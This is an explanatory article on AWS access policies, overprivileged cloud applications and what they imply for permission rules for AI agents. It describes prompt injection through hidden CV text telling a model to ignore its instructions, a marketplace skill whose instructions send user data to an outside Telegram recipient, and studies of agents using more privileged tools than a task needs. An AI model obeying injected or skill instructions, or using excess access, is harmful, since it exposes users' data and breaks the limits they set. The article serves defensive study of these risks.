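# What cloud access policy mistakes teach about permission rules for AI agents

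## How permission rules work in a cloud account and around an AI agent

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out storage, computing power and databases over the internet. People and programs use these services by sending requests, such as to read a file or delete a server. Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of a cloud platform that decides whether to allow each request, based on policies, which are sets of allow and deny rules that the customer writes. Customers have been writing these rules for well over a decade, and the rules often permit far more than the work needs. AI agents, in which a language model acts by calling software tools, now need permission rules too, and engineers are borrowing the cloud's rule languages and methods of analysis to write them. How well these methods suit agents depends on how both systems work.

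### One request, one policy

For each request, the platform assembles a set of facts called the context. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* lists its main parts: the principal (who is asking), the action (what they want to do) and the resource (what they want to do it to). The context also includes details such as the network address the request came from. The platform normally authenticates the principal first, though according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* a few services, such as the file store Amazon S3, accept some anonymous requests. An evaluation engine then compares the request with the relevant policies and returns allow or deny.

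A policy in the AWS language is a list of statements. Each statement has an effect, either allow or deny, and names the principals, actions and resources it covers, with optional conditions. It matches a request when the principal, the action and the resource all fall under it and every condition holds. Actions and resources may contain wildcards: an asterisk stands for any number of characters, a question mark for exactly one. Write $A_1, \dots, A_m$ for the allow statements and $D_1, \dots, D_n$ for the deny statements, each true if it matches the request. The engine allows the request exactly when this formula is true:

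$$(A_1 \lor \dots \lor A_m) \land \neg (D_1 \lor \dots \lor D_n)$$

A request succeeds if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. A request that matches no statement therefore fails, and a single matching deny blocks access however many allows match. The order of the statements makes no difference.

AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* contains an example small enough to check by hand. A user called Carlos has a policy for S3, where files sit in containers called buckets. Apart from a statement that lets him list buckets, it comes to two rules. One allows every S3 action (`s3:*`) on the bucket `amzn-s3-demo-bucket-carlossalazar` and on anything whose name starts with that bucket's name and a slash. The other denies every S3 action on any resource that matches `arn:aws:s3:::*log*`, where the part before the first asterisk is the standard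 opening of an S3 resource name. Suppose Carlos makes three requests, and no other policy applies:

| Request | Does the allow match? | Does the deny match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save `report.pdf` in his own bucket | Yes | No | Allow |
| Save `report.pdf` in a colleague's bucket | No | No | Deny |
| Save `catalog.pdf` in his own bucket | Yes | Yes | Deny |

In the last row, Carlos cannot save his catalogue in a bucket that he otherwise controls completely, because "catalog" contains "log". AWS explains the deny rule as keeping him out of any bucket with "log" in its name. But a file's full name consists of the bucket, a slash and the file name, and the rule's asterisks match any characters, including the slash. The rule therefore also blocks files with "log" in their own names.

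Someone who is wrongly denied access will at least find out, because the request fails. Saltzer and Schroeder defended denial by default on roughly these grounds in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to shut out someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, which nobody notices in normal use. Wildcards weaken this argument, because an allow statement with too broad a pattern is a mistake in granting access that lets extra requests through and produces no error message.

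### When several policies apply

The table shows two kinds of denial. The request to the colleague's bucket was denied because no rule allowed it, which AWS calls an implicit deny. The catalogue request was denied because a rule specifically prohibited it, which is an explicit deny. Another policy can sometimes override an implicit deny, but never an explicit one.

That matters because an AWS account holds policies in several places. An identity-based policy belongs to a user or to a role, which is an identity that people or programs take on temporarily. A resource-based policy belongs to a resource, such as a bucket, and names the principals allowed to use it. Within one account, an allow in either policy is enough for most resources. The colleague could therefore give Carlos access to her bucket without changing his policy, and a reviewer who reads only Carlos's policies would miss it.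 AWS (2025) notes that encryption keys are an exception because the key's own policy must grant access.

A permissions boundary sets an upper limit on what identity-based policies can give a user or role. It grants nothing itself, so a permission in one of those policies takes effect only if the boundary also allows it. In AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user called Shirley has a boundary that covers storage, monitoring and virtual servers, but her only permissions policy lets her create new users. The two don't overlap, so Shirley can do nothing.

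The boundary does not limit every grant, however. Let $I$ be the requests that identity-based policies allow, $R$ those that resource-based policies allow, $B$ those inside the boundary and $D$ those that any policy explicitly denies. If the resource-based policy names a role, AWS permits $((I \cup R) \cap B) \setminus D$. If it names a user directly, the boundary does not limit that grant, and AWS permits $((I \cap B) \cup R) \setminus D$. In AWS's example, a user called Nikhil can read a stored secret because the secret's own policy allows it, although his boundary does not include the secrets service. He still cannot access the log bucket, because the boundary explicitly denies it. An administrator who wants a firm limit in such cases therefore has to write an explicit deny.

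Permission to grant permissions makes it even harder to work out what a user can do. Zhang, the user who set up Nikhil's account, has a boundary that includes no storage actions, but he may create users who can read and write storage. AWS comments that whoever delegated this job to Zhang in effect trusts him with the storage too. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described the general problem. To find out whether a person could ever open a file, one must check whether they have access, whether they can change who has access, whether they can change who may make that change, and so on.

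### How much to grant

AWS policies are written in JSON, a structured text format, so engineers can manage them like program code. In this practice, called policy-as-code, they keep versions of the policies, have colleagues review them, and use software to test and analyse them. Because the policies have an exact meaning, engineers can use a solver to answer questions about all possible requests at once. A solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist.

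Reviewers usually apply the standard of least privilege, which means granting a program or user only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Overprivilege is the set of permissions granted beyond those needed. Carlos's policy allows every S3 action on his bucket, including deleting the bucket. If his job is to save reports, most of those permissions are overprivilege.

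Granted permissions are easier to determine than needed permissions. An analyst can use the policies to work out which permissions are granted, either slowly by hand or with a solver. The account doesn't record which permissions are needed, so someone has to estimate them from the program's code, logs of past use or knowledge of the job.

### What an agent adds

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as AI models that act for users by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. In its example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. Because the model cannot open a mailbox itself, it outputs a tool call, which is structured text with the name of a tool and some arguments. An orchestrator, the ordinary software around the model,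 executes the call and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then outputs another call, perhaps to fetch one of the emails, and the loop continues until it outputs a final answer.

Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for discovering and calling tools that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes the steps: the user's application passes the request to the model, a client library turns the model's output into protocol messages, and a server matches each message to a tool. A sample call on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog names the tool `search` and supplies one argument, the query "otters".

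An AI agent's tool call resembles a cloud request. The tool corresponds to the action, and the arguments often identify the resource. The principal is harder to identify because the orchestrator commonly executes calls with the credentials of the user or a shared service account. For instance, the NSA found that users of the GitHub MCP server give its tools blanket access to act on their behalf, which can cover both private and public code repositories. A service that checks only the user's credentials applies the user's permissions whether the user wanted the call or the model produced it by mistake.

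One safeguard is to have a person approve the agent's tool calls. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it does not require any particular way of asking. Another safeguard is a gateway, a service between the agent and its tools that checks each call against a policy. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway whose rules are written in Cedar, an open-source authorization language, and can refer to the user's identity and the call's arguments. The check runs outside the agent's code, so the same request gets the same result whatever led the model to make it.

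A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it, so any call that takes another route violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access. Some gateways also don't read the whole call. The July 2026 version of MCP puts the tool's name in a message header so that a gateway can authorize calls quickly, without opening the message body. In the sample call above, however, the query is in the body, so a gateway that reads only the header can block all `search` calls but cannot tell one search from another.

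### The confused deputy

Even a complete check can return the wrong answer for the situation. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the administrators gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

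In policy terms, the principal, action and resource all matched an allow rule. The failure occurred because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy considered the obvious fixes. Checking for the billing file's name fails because other files in the directory are sensitive too, and banning writes to the whole directory would block users with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

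Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass.

The same fault has appeared in the software around agents. Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* describes a server that connects many agent applications to an outside service under one fixed identity. A user consents once, and the browser stores a cookie recording the consent. An attacker then registers a new application with the server and sends the user a crafted link. When the user opens the link, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives an access code. The conventional remedy is to require the server to ask for the user's consent separately for each application.

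### Instructions hidden in data

Language models are a harder case because they have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

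Filters for suspicious phrases are a weak substitute because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction, and the instruction need not look like a command. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people.

David C concludes that a model is an "inherently confusable" deputy. Developers can reduce the risk but should not expect to remove it, and they should plan as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. On that assumption, the agent's permissions set the limit on the damage, which is a strong reason to borrow from cloud access policy. Excess permissions are also more dangerous in an agent than in an ordinary program, where they may sit idle for years, because an injected instruction can make the agent use them immediately.

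Agents cannot ignore everything they read, though. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool documentation is also outside text, and it has to change what an agent does. An agent summarising one software issue may find that it depends on a second and sensibly summarise both. They compare this to programs that load new code while running, such as web browsers. Browsers limit the risk by tracking where each script came from and restricting what it can reach, but agents mostly lack a reliable record of where an instruction came from.

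### Fixed code and choices at run time

Apart from such programs, deployed software gives an engineer who sets its permissions something definite to study. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a phone app, which performs a fixed set of tasks. Its developer declares the permissions it requests, and a reviewer can read the code for evidence of whether it needs them, though the reviewer may still get the answer wrong.

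A reviewer can read an agent's orchestrator and tool definitions but can't tell from them which calls the model will make. The same prompt can produce different calls on different runs, and text that arrives at one step can change the next. The permissions an agent needs also depend on the task. An agent told to comment on a particular issue needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If it is then told to summarise the issue, it still needs to read the page but no longer needs to write anything. A standing policy that covers both tasks is too broad for the second.

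The actions may also be too vague to govern. `s3:GetObject` on a named bucket has a definite meaning, but some browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule that allows clicking could let an agent delete a page as well as open one. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that applies its rules to the web requests those clicks produce, where reading and deleting are easier to tell apart.

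## How common overly broad cloud permissions are, and what causes them

Most cloud programs have fixed code, so researchers can estimate which permissions they need by reading it, whereas an agent's needs change with its task. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, did this for 789 applications on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs without the customer managing a server. By their count, the applications held 538,390 permissions and needed 1,896, so 99.65% were excess. A few applications with very broad policies inflate the total, and the median application held nine permissions and needed one.

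### Estimating need from source code

Yeboah-Duako and Datta collected public GitHub projects in October 2025, keeping those that had at least ten stars and used the Serverless Framework, a deployment tool. The tool's configuration file can hold an application's permissions, so the researchers could compare code and policy in one place. Of 2,244 AWS applications in the programming languages they covered, 886 defined a policy for at least one function. The analysis finished on 789 of these, with 1,293 functions in total. The results describe open-source projects, including some starter templates, so companies' private systems may differ.

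Their tool, PrivLess, uses a table of the permissions that each call to AWS requires. The names often match. For example, the call `s3.getObject` needs the permission `s3:GetObject`. But if the call requests a particular version of a file, it needs `s3:GetObjectVersion` instead. The researchers built the table with six methods, which draw on the naming convention, AWS's list of valid permissions, notes in AWS's programming libraries and similar evidence. The results of most of these methods count as weighted votes, and PrivLess picks the permission with the highest total.

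PrivLess then uses static analysis, which means it reads the code without running it. For each function, it follows the code into shared modules, lists the AWS calls it finds and looks up the permissions they require. Let $G_f$ be the set of permissions that function $f$ holds, with every wildcard expanded, and $R_f$ the set that PrivLess infers it needs. The overprivilege is $G_f \setminus R_f$.

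Because static analysis can miss a call, PrivLess moves some granted permissions back into $R_f$ before counting. A permission qualifies if the function already uses the same AWS service and no other function in the application visibly needs that permission. It must also fit the access the function already has, so a read-only function cannot regain a write permission. PrivLess also drops from $R_f$ anything the developer never granted, on the assumption that the application works under its existing policy.

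One of the applications is a starter template for a web service that stores records in a database. Its five functions create, list, fetch, update and delete records. A single policy gives all five the same six database permissions, for a total of 30 grants, but each function needs only one permission because it makes only one call. PrivLess cuts the 30 grants to five. No function uses the sixth permission, `dynamodb:Query`, but removing it from all five would eliminate only five grants. The other 20 excess grants exist because the functions share a policy. As a result, an attacker who took over the function that lists records could also delete them.

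A reduced policy is useful only if the application still runs. The researchers tested this on five applications, one of which would not deploy. On an emulator that imitates AWS, 29 of 31 functions behaved the same under the reduced policy as under the original, including six that failed under both. Only one function broke because of a reduced policy, after PrivLess missed a call made through a third-party library. On AWS itself, only 21 of the 31 functions behaved the same, mostly because deployment problems stopped nine from running. The researchers also tried actions that PrivLess had removed, and every attempt failed, as intended. These results are encouraging, but four working applications are limited evidence about the other 785.

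### How a few wildcards dominate the total

Applications held about 682 permissions on average, but the median was nine, and wildcards explain most of the gap. The 184 applications (23.3%) whose policies had a wildcard in an action averaged 2,878 permissions each, while the other 605 averaged about 15. Based on these averages, the applications with wildcards held about 98% of all the permissions in the study, so the 99.65% figure mostly reflects those applications.

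Most of the 184 used a wildcard for a whole service, such as `s3:*`, but ten used a bare `*`, which grants every action in AWS. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AWS engineers, reports that AWS now has more than 20,000 actions. If PrivLess expands `*` to roughly that many, ten applications with one function each would account for over a third of the total.

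The counting method probably inflates the total further. In their case studies, Yeboah-Duako and Datta count a granted permission once for every function that holds it, but a needed permission only once per application. For example, a photo-management application has 18 functions that share 29 permissions, which makes 522 grants. PrivLess removed seven face-recognition permissions that no code used and left every function with the other 22. They report this as a drop from 522 to 22, or 95.8%. Counting both sides per function gives a drop from 522 to 396, or 24%. If they calculated the overall totals the same way, 99.65% is too high, although the excess would still be very large because of the broadest wildcards.

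The researchers classify 376 applications, or 47.7%, as overprivileged, but this figure may be too low. They count only 59.2% of the applications with action wildcards as overprivileged, which would mean that the rest need every action their wildcards cover. That is hard to believe of an application with `s3:*`. Perhaps the classification leaves out applications in which PrivLess found no AWS calls to compare with the policy.

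Some excess permissions matter more than others. Privilege escalation permissions let their holder obtain further permissions, much as Zhang could by creating new users. The abstract reports that 18.8% of applications have unnecessary permissions of this kind, but the counts in the results give 9.4%. Of the 789 applications, 93 (11.8%) hold such permissions and 19 need them, which leaves 74 that don't. Twelve applications could disable the logs or alarms that would expose an intruder, and none of them needed to.

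The researchers also compared applications by the scope of their policies. In 699 applications, or 88.6%, all the functions shared one global policy. The share of permissions that PrivLess would remove was about 74% for this group, about 41% for the 52 applications with a separate policy for each function, and 88% for the 19 that combined both kinds. These figures are lower than 99.65%, presumably because they average the percentages of individual applications, which gives a few enormous policies less weight.

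Separate policies probably help, since most of the excess in the starter template came from functions sharing a policy. The comparison doesn't prove this, though, because developers who write a policy for each function may be more careful in other ways. Even their policies contained many permissions that PrivLess would remove.

### What the industry surveys count

Surveys of live cloud accounts avoid the bias towards open-source projects, but most come from companies that sell products to address the problem. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* and *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* both end with an invitation to try the company's product for removing unused permissions. Unit 42, which published a survey in 2022, is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, a seller of cloud security software. Datadog sells a product that flags risky permissions, and the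 data in its two most relevant surveys, the 2024 and 2026 editions of *State of Cloud Security*, come from its own customers.

| Survey | Result | Test and time window | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Over 90% of identities use less than 5% of their permissions | Recorded use, no window given | Over 150 organizations |
| Unit 42, 2022 | 99% of identities have excessive permissions | No use for 60 days or more | Over 680,000 identities in over 200 organizations |
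| Microsoft, 2023 | Identities use 1% of their permissions | Recorded use, with a 90-day window for inactive identities | Over 500 risk assessments |
| Datadog, 2024 | Over 18% of AWS virtual servers are overprivileged | What the permissions allow, in September 2024 | Thousands of organizations |
| Datadog, 2026 | 30% of AWS users with access keys have one over three years old | Age of the key, in September 2026 | Thousands of organizations |

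The 99% and the 18% are compatible because they measure different things. Unit 42 counts an identity as having excessive permissions if it leaves any unused, whether it uses 49 of 50 or one of 10,000. Datadog's 2024 figure covers only servers whose permissions would let an intruder do serious damage, even if those permissions have been used. It found that 17.6% of servers had excessive access to data, such as the ability to read every storage bucket in the account, and 2.8% had a route to full administrator rights. So nearly every identity has permissions that could be removed, but far fewer have excess permissions that are clearly dangerous.

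The arithmetic behind the PrivLess total also explains much of Microsoft's 1% figure. Microsoft classified more than half of all identities as "super admins", with access to every permission and every resource, and even a busy administrator can use only a small part of that. AWS now has 20,000 actions, so someone who used 200 different ones in three months would be using only 1% of them, and that percentage falls whenever AWS adds an action. Use did not necessarily drop from 5% to 1% between the two reports, because their samples differ and the 2021 figure is a ceiling that most identities fell below, while the 2023 figure is a single overall percentage.

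Datadog's November 2026 survey is the most recent. It has no figure for unused or excess permissions, but it measures conditions that make them more or less dangerous. The share of AWS users with keys over three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30%, and anyone who steals a key gets all its owner's permissions. The share of organizations that run virtual servers in their management account rose from 9% to 14% in a year. An intruder in that account could reach all the organization's other accounts. More organizations now reduce the danger with a data perimeter, a set of rules that reject requests from outside trusted accounts or networks. Their share rose from 40% in 2025 to 55%.

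Other vendors do publish current figures for excess permissions. Tenable (2026) found "critical excessive permissions" in 52% of non-human identities, such as those that programs use, and in 37% of human ones. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) found that employees used 4% of their permissions over 90 days, but it covers business applications rather than cloud accounts. The problem clearly persists, but none of these figures is a neutral estimate of its current size.

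### Unused and unneeded permissions

The usage surveys and PrivLess also measure different things. Let $G$ be the permissions an identity holds, $N$ those it needs and $U_t$ those it uses during a period $t$. A usage survey measures unused permissions, $G \setminus U_t$, whereas overprivilege means unneeded permissions, $G \setminus N$. If an identity uses only what it needs, every unneeded permission is also unused, so the survey gives an upper limit on overprivilege.

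An unused permission may still be needed. Permission to restore a database from a backup may go unused for years and then be essential when the database fails. A review of 60 or 90 days of logs can also miss a program that runs once a year to close the financial accounts. Anyone who uses logs to decide which permissions to remove has to allow for such cases.

A program can also use a permission it does not need. For example, it might list every file in a bucket to find one whose name it already has. The logs would show regular use of the listing permission, although a small change to the code would make it unnecessary.

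PrivLess doesn't depend on a time window, because its static analysis finds a call to the backup service even if that call has never run. But the analysis may miss calls made through third-party libraries and label a needed permission as excess. It may also count a call in code that no longer runs and label an unneeded permission as needed. A permission is safer to remove if it is absent from both the code and a long record of use than if it is absent from only one of them.

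### Why developers grant too much

Developers notice a missing permission when the application fails, but nothing alerts them to an extra one. Filieri and colleagues describe developers who avoid choosing permissions by attaching either an administrator policy or a rule that allows every action on every resource, and who then put off narrowing it indefinitely.

Developers grant overly broad permissions partly because they lack a complete official list of the permissions each AWS call needs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta write that no cloud provider publishes a comprehensive one, so they had to build their own. In November 2025, shortly after they had collected their applications, AWS (2025) expanded its machine-readable reference data to list the permissions that individual operations need. But according to AWS's documentation, the list omits some services and leaves out permissions for calls that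 one service makes to another on the user's behalf.

These indirect calls are easy to overlook. Filieri and colleagues describe a program that saves a file in an S3 bucket. If the bucket encrypts its contents with a key that the customer manages, S3 asks AWS's key service for a data key. The program's own policy must allow that request, even though the key service appears nowhere in the program's code. IAM Policy Autopilot, the tool that Filieri and colleagues built to generate policies from code, uses a list of such dependencies that AWS experts compiled by hand. One of the ten test applications failed because the list was missing an entry for a data warehouse service. Developers outside AWS have less information about these dependencies than the experts who compiled the list.

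Developers can also grant too much access by copying every permission that the official map lists for an operation. For reading a file from S3, the map lists six permissions, some of which concern legal holds, retention settings and older versions. A plain read may need only one of them.

Wildcards save developers from looking up the exact permission. They also save space, which matters because AWS limits a customer-written policy to 6,144 characters. But they can grant far more access than an application needs. One code-sharing site in the PrivLess study granted all ten of its functions every action in S3 and every action in an image-recognition service. Only the upload function used either service, and it needed one action from each. With six database permissions added, the policy came to 3,110 grants. A wildcard can also grant more access over time, because it covers any new action whose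 name matches. AWS added 1,760 operations in 2025.

When functions or servers share a policy, any unnecessary permissions in it go to all of them. A restaurant-ordering application in the study gave all 11 of its functions permission to perform every action in CodeDeploy, the AWS service for releasing new versions of software. Those permissions made up 517 of the application's 570 grants, but only the deployment system needed them, and no function ever called CodeDeploy. Orca Security, another vendor, found that 12% of organizations had attached a single permissive role to more than 50 virtual servers.

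Copied templates are another cause. A developer who starts from the five-function template gets its shared policy along with its code, and has no reason to revisit the policy as long as everything works. Yeboah-Duako and Datta did not count how many projects had copied a policy, so the size of the effect is unknown. Permissions also remain after plans change. The photo application had face-recognition permissions for a feature that was either removed or never built.

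Providers' defaults have a similar effect on a larger scale. In 2024, Datadog found that 33% of virtual machines on Google Cloud had sensitive permissions through a default identity. Of all the machines, 13% had broad editing rights over their project and another 20% could read all of its stored files. Datadog recommended turning off these automatic grants of permissions.

### Policies that the provider writes

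Cloud providers also offer ready-made policies for common jobs, called managed policies. AWS has 1,473 of them. They save developers from learning the permission system, but each has to suit many customers, so it grants more permissions than most of them need. Unit 42 found that providers' built-in policies had 2.5 times more permissions than policies customers managed themselves, according to SC Media's *Vast majority of cloud users have cloud identities that are too permissive*.

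Filieri and colleagues measured the excess more directly. They took ten AI-generated test applications and found a minimal policy for each by removing permissions and rerunning the application until removing any more would break it. An optimization program then chose the managed policies that covered this minimum with the fewest extra actions. Even this selection granted, on average, 51 times as many actions as the minimal policy. A developer choosing by hand would probably grant even more. The test is limited because the applications were small and the researchers left out grants that applied only under certain conditions.

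Custom policies can be much narrower. Filieri and colleagues also examined a larger chatbot application, for which AWS developers had written specific policies and attached some managed ones. For 12 of its components, these policies contained on average 1.6 times as many actions as those that IAM Policy Autopilot generated. This comparison is less exact, because the tool's policies are broader than necessary and one of the 12 components failed most of its tests with them. Even so, the ratio is far below the several hundred that wildcards produce.

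A managed policy can allow more than its name suggests. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) gives the example of `AWSMarketplaceFullAccess`, which appears to be about buying software. A person with this policy can start a virtual server, assign it a more powerful role and so gain full control of the account.

Customers have to keep rechecking managed policies because the provider can change them. On December 21, 2021, AWS accidentally changed the policy that its support systems use in customers' accounts, allowing those systems to read files in S3. Support was meant to see only information about resources, not their contents. AWS reversed the change after about eight and a half hours. According to Check Point's *Leave It to The Machine*, customers could not have edited or removed the policy.

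AWS (2021) stated that nobody used the permission or could have, because only its own support systems can take on the role and those systems have no function for opening S3 files. By that account, a second barrier prevented any harm. But a customer's review of the policy on December 20 would have been out of date two days later, even if the customer had changed nothing. AWS publishes every change to its managed policies, so customers can monitor them, though there are many. It updated this same support policy again on October 26, 2026.

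### Too many resources

Most of the figures so far count actions, but a policy can also cover too many resources. In the PrivLess study, 630 applications, or 79.8%, had a wildcard in a resource. Some of these wildcards are reasonable, such as `bucket/images/*`, which limits a function to one folder, and PrivLess generates such patterns itself. But 354 applications used a bare `*`, which applies the permitted actions to every matching resource in the account. PrivLess counts `s3:GetObject` as one permission whether it covers a single bucket or all of them, so its totals don't reflect access to too many resources.

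The 2019 breach at the American bank Capital One shows how much harm overly broad permissions can do. An intruder gained control of one component in the bank's AWS account and used its permissions to read files that the component had no reason to open. Yeboah-Duako and Datta, citing a 2022 analysis of the breach by Khan and colleagues, write that wildcard resources exposed more than 700 buckets and sensitive customer data. Stealing files requires little more than permission to list and read them, so removing hundreds of unused actions from the component's policy would have done little to protect customers if the component could still list and read files in every bucket.

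## How agents come to hold and use too much access

Cloud developers often grant too much access when they write a policy for a new program. People who deploy AI agents often don't write a policy at all and instead let the agent use an existing identity, so the agent gets all of that identity's permissions, including those it doesn't need.

### Borrowed identities

The easiest way to give an agent access is to run it under the account of the person it works for. An agent that Carlos asked to save a report could also delete his bucket, because his policy allows every S3 action on it. Another common choice is a service account that several agents or programs share. If one of them reads invoices and another sends email, the account needs both permissions, so each can do both jobs. The logs may also show only the shared account's name, which makes it hard to work out which of them needs which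 permission.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports how common these arrangements are, based on a poll by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, sponsored the poll. Of the organizations that responded, 43% said their agents use shared service accounts, 31% said agents act under a human user's identity, and only 36% said they give agents their own identities. The answers overlap because many organizations use several arrangements. Only 32% said they could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

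How much excess access an agent inherits depends on whose account it uses. Oso's finding that employees used only 4% of their permissions comes from a study of 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Oso, which sells authorization software, ran the study with the data security company Cyera. The 4% is low partly because, in most applications, only four workers in 100 took any action. Those who did used 17% of the permissions available to them.

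Even 17% may understate the problem, because Oso counts permission to read documents as fully used once someone opens one. By a separate count, workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach. Thirty-one percent of workers could modify or delete sensitive data. Oso warns that an agent with the same access could go through every reachable record in seconds, but labels this an illustration. The measurements cover people, and nobody has shown that agents use inherited permissions to that extent.

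Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organizations had cloud roles with critical or high excess permissions that AWS's AI services could take on immediately. This figure doesn't show how many agents have such roles, or whether any agent has used the extra permissions.

### Keys and tools within reach

Agents also get access through keys that stay valid for a long time. In Baron's poll, 20% of organizations said they replace their agents' credentials continuously or after each use. Another 21% do so monthly or less often, 9% rarely or never, and 33% didn't know. Half of the respondents said that setting up authentication for a typical agent takes at least a day, and Baron suggests that this effort makes shared accounts and long-lived keys tempting shortcuts. Tenable found unused or unrotated keys tied to high-risk identities in 65% of organizations. Such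 keys are a particular problem around agents that can read files, since an agent may find a key that nobody meant to give it.

Agents also get too much access from the tools they are given. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, give the example of a user who asks an agent about a calendar. The agent needs only a tool that reads the calendar, but it may also have tools that search the user's whole workspace, including email and files. Developers have a reason to leave such tools on, because they don't know what the next request will be.

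An agent with a fixed tool list needs every tool that any of its tasks requires, so during one task it also holds tools that only other tasks need. If an agent handles 20 kinds of task and each needs two tools that no other task uses, the agent has 40 tools and 38 of them are unnecessary at any moment. The starter template in the PrivLess study had a similar fault, with five functions sharing one policy. Its developer could fix that by writing a separate policy for each function, but a single agent may perform all 20 tasks, so a separate policy for each agent would not remove the excess.

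### Skills that do more than the user asked

Users can also give an agent more access by installing a skill, a package the agent uses to do a certain kind of job. A skill contains a short description, a file of instructions in ordinary language and sometimes scripts. The agent uses the description to pick a skill for the user's request, then loads the instructions and runs any scripts they specify.

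*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a skill called "deep-work", which records periods of concentrated work and charts them. To show a user last week's chart, the agent needs to read some local records. But the skill's instructions also tell the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect and send network settings and the history of commands typed on the computer.

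Sending the report would be appropriate if the user had asked for that, so Wu and colleagues define overprivilege for an action $a$ and a request $p$ together. They consider only sensitive types of action, such as reading private data, sending data out, running commands or making lasting changes. For those,

$$\text{OverPriv}(a,p) = \neg\text{Auth}(a,p) \lor \text{Unnec}(a,p)$$

where $\text{Auth}$ means that the request authorizes the action, and $\text{Unnec}$ means that the agent could complete the task without it.

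The SkillScope tool first maps the steps in a skill's instructions and scripts, then uses a language model to pick out those that look suspicious. For each suspicious step, it generates user requests that should lead to that step and runs the skill twice per request in an isolated environment, once as written and once without the step. A model then judges whether the request authorized the step and whether the second run still did the job.

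The researchers collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and broken packages. SkillScope confirmed overprivilege in 6,590 of these, or 9.6%. In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, it detected 95 of the 100 overprivileged ones and wrongly flagged six of the 100 harmless ones. The 9.6% looks roughly right, because the researchers also checked 300 of the flagged marketplace skills by hand and estimated from them that about 94% of the findings were correct. That check matters because harmless skills are far more common in the marketplaces than in the test, so at the test's false alarm rate more than half of the 6,590 could be mistakes.

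The written instructions were the only source of the excess in 5,092 of the 6,590 skills (77%), and an analysis of code alone, like PrivLess's, would miss all of these. The study doesn't separate malicious skill authors from careless ones. Both can write the same instruction, and the agent may follow it either way.

SkillScope also confirmed overprivilege in 7,033 of the 16,743 requests it generated. It wrote these requests specifically to reach suspicious steps, so the 42% rate is not an estimate of how often overprivilege happens in ordinary use.

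Wu and colleagues also used SkillScope to repair the skills by making each excessive action conditional. For example, the agent should send the report only if the user asks for it. On the skills SkillScope had correctly flagged in the 200-skill test, this cut excessive actions across the test requests from 472 to 54, and the agent still completed every legitimate task. However, the condition is usually another written instruction, and the agent sometimes missed it among the surrounding text, which can't happen with an explicit deny in a cloud policy.

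### Choosing the stronger tool

Excess access is a bigger problem if agents use it when they don't need to. Yang and colleagues tested whether they do, using 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and education. In each scenario, the agent received a harmless request and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three tools had limited privileges and three had more than the task needed. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the limited tools were sufficient.

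The agent had up to five turns. Each weaker tool returned a temporary error the first time the agent called it, such as a lost connection, and worked the second time. The stronger tools worked immediately. The researchers counted a run as overprivileged if the agent used a stronger tool while it still had a weaker one it hadn't tried. Formally, let $U_i$ be the sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out at step $i$, and $p(t)$ the privilege level of tool $t$. Choosing tool $t_h$ is overprivileged if

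$$\exists\, t_\ell \in U_i \ \text{ such that } \ p(t_\ell) < p(t_h)$$

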